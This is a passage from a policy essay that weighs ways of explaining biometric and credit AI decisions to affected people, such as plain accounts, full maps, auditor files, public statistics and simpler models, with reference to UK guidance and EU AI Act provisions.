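| A plain-language account without a map | The facts needed to object, with little exposure if the letter goes astray | They cannot check whether it is true |
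| A full map for the person alone | A chance to spot an obvious fault or consult an expert | The map can leak, and others may press them to share it |
| A detailed file for an auditor or authority | Someone with the necessary data can test the explanation | They depend on how quickly and carefully that person works |
| Public statistics only | Evidence of how often the system errs, and for whom | They learn nothing about their own decision |
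| A requirement for simpler models | Reasons that people can follow and recalculate | Possibly more mistakes, and inputs that are easier to recover |

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) suggests what a plain account could contain. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote this guidance with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, which data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's effects on people. Only some of this concerns the model's calculation. The guidance also warns that an explanation can reveal other people's personal data.

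The British guidance is more detailed than Article 86 but creates no right of its own. It also predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions while keeping stricter rules for special category data. Under that Act, organisations must still give people information about significant automated decisions and a way to contest them. Combining a right like Article 86 with guidance like the British one would give people an enforceable right and organisations a clear standard for a good explanation.

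A plain account for Marta would include the time of the search, the score and threshold, the error rate in tests, who confirmed the match, and how to have another person review it. This would probably satisfy Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision but does not require a map.

A full map shows Marta nothing sensitive about herself that she doesn't already know. The danger is that a relative, employer or insurer may later ask to see the report. Giving the map only to Marta also doesn't protect Lena if it includes Lena's photograph. An organisation could offer to show Marta the map in person, so she doesn't have to store a copy.

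An auditor can receive a much more detailed file without exposing Lena to Marta. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documents through the authority that supervises the system. That authority can request them from the system's maker or user. But the power covers only documents that exist under the AI Act, and many of the duties to produce them don't begin until December 2027.

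Public statistics can support a person's objection even though they don't describe that person. Suppose 40,000 people attend a match and the gate wrongly stops one in 10,000, or four people. If it also stops five fans who are banned, four of the nine alarms are false. A steward who knows this has good reason to take Marta's denial seriously. The stadium should not break the figures down too finely, because a table with only one banned woman over 70 could identify her.

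Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for simpler models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If people can follow the model itself, they do not need a separate explanation that might be wrong. Rudin also disputes that simpler models must be less accurate. The 2019 gait study supports her view, since a linear model performed best in it. Face recognition is harder, because the software has to cope with changes in lighting, angle and age.

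Simpler models also make some leaks worse, as the recovery of inputs from a linear model's Shapley values showed. If regulators required simpler models, they would therefore need strict rules about who receives the individual explanations. This requirement suits credit scoring better than face matching, because a credit customer who already knows the inputs can check the calculation and has the most to gain from knowing the reasons.

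When someone disputes a biometric match, it is probably best to give them a plain account of the decision and to give an independent checker a detailed file and a short deadline. When the dispute is about the reasons for a decision, as with credit or emotion recognition, the person should also be able to see which factors counted. In both cases the organisation has to keep enough data to repeat the decision, which conflicts with the advice to delete explanations early.

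A fixed retention period could limit that exposure, but it should begin when the organisation tells the person about the decision. The man in Vienna learned of the search a year and two weeks after it took place. If the police had deleted the file one year after the search, he would have been too late to have the match checked.
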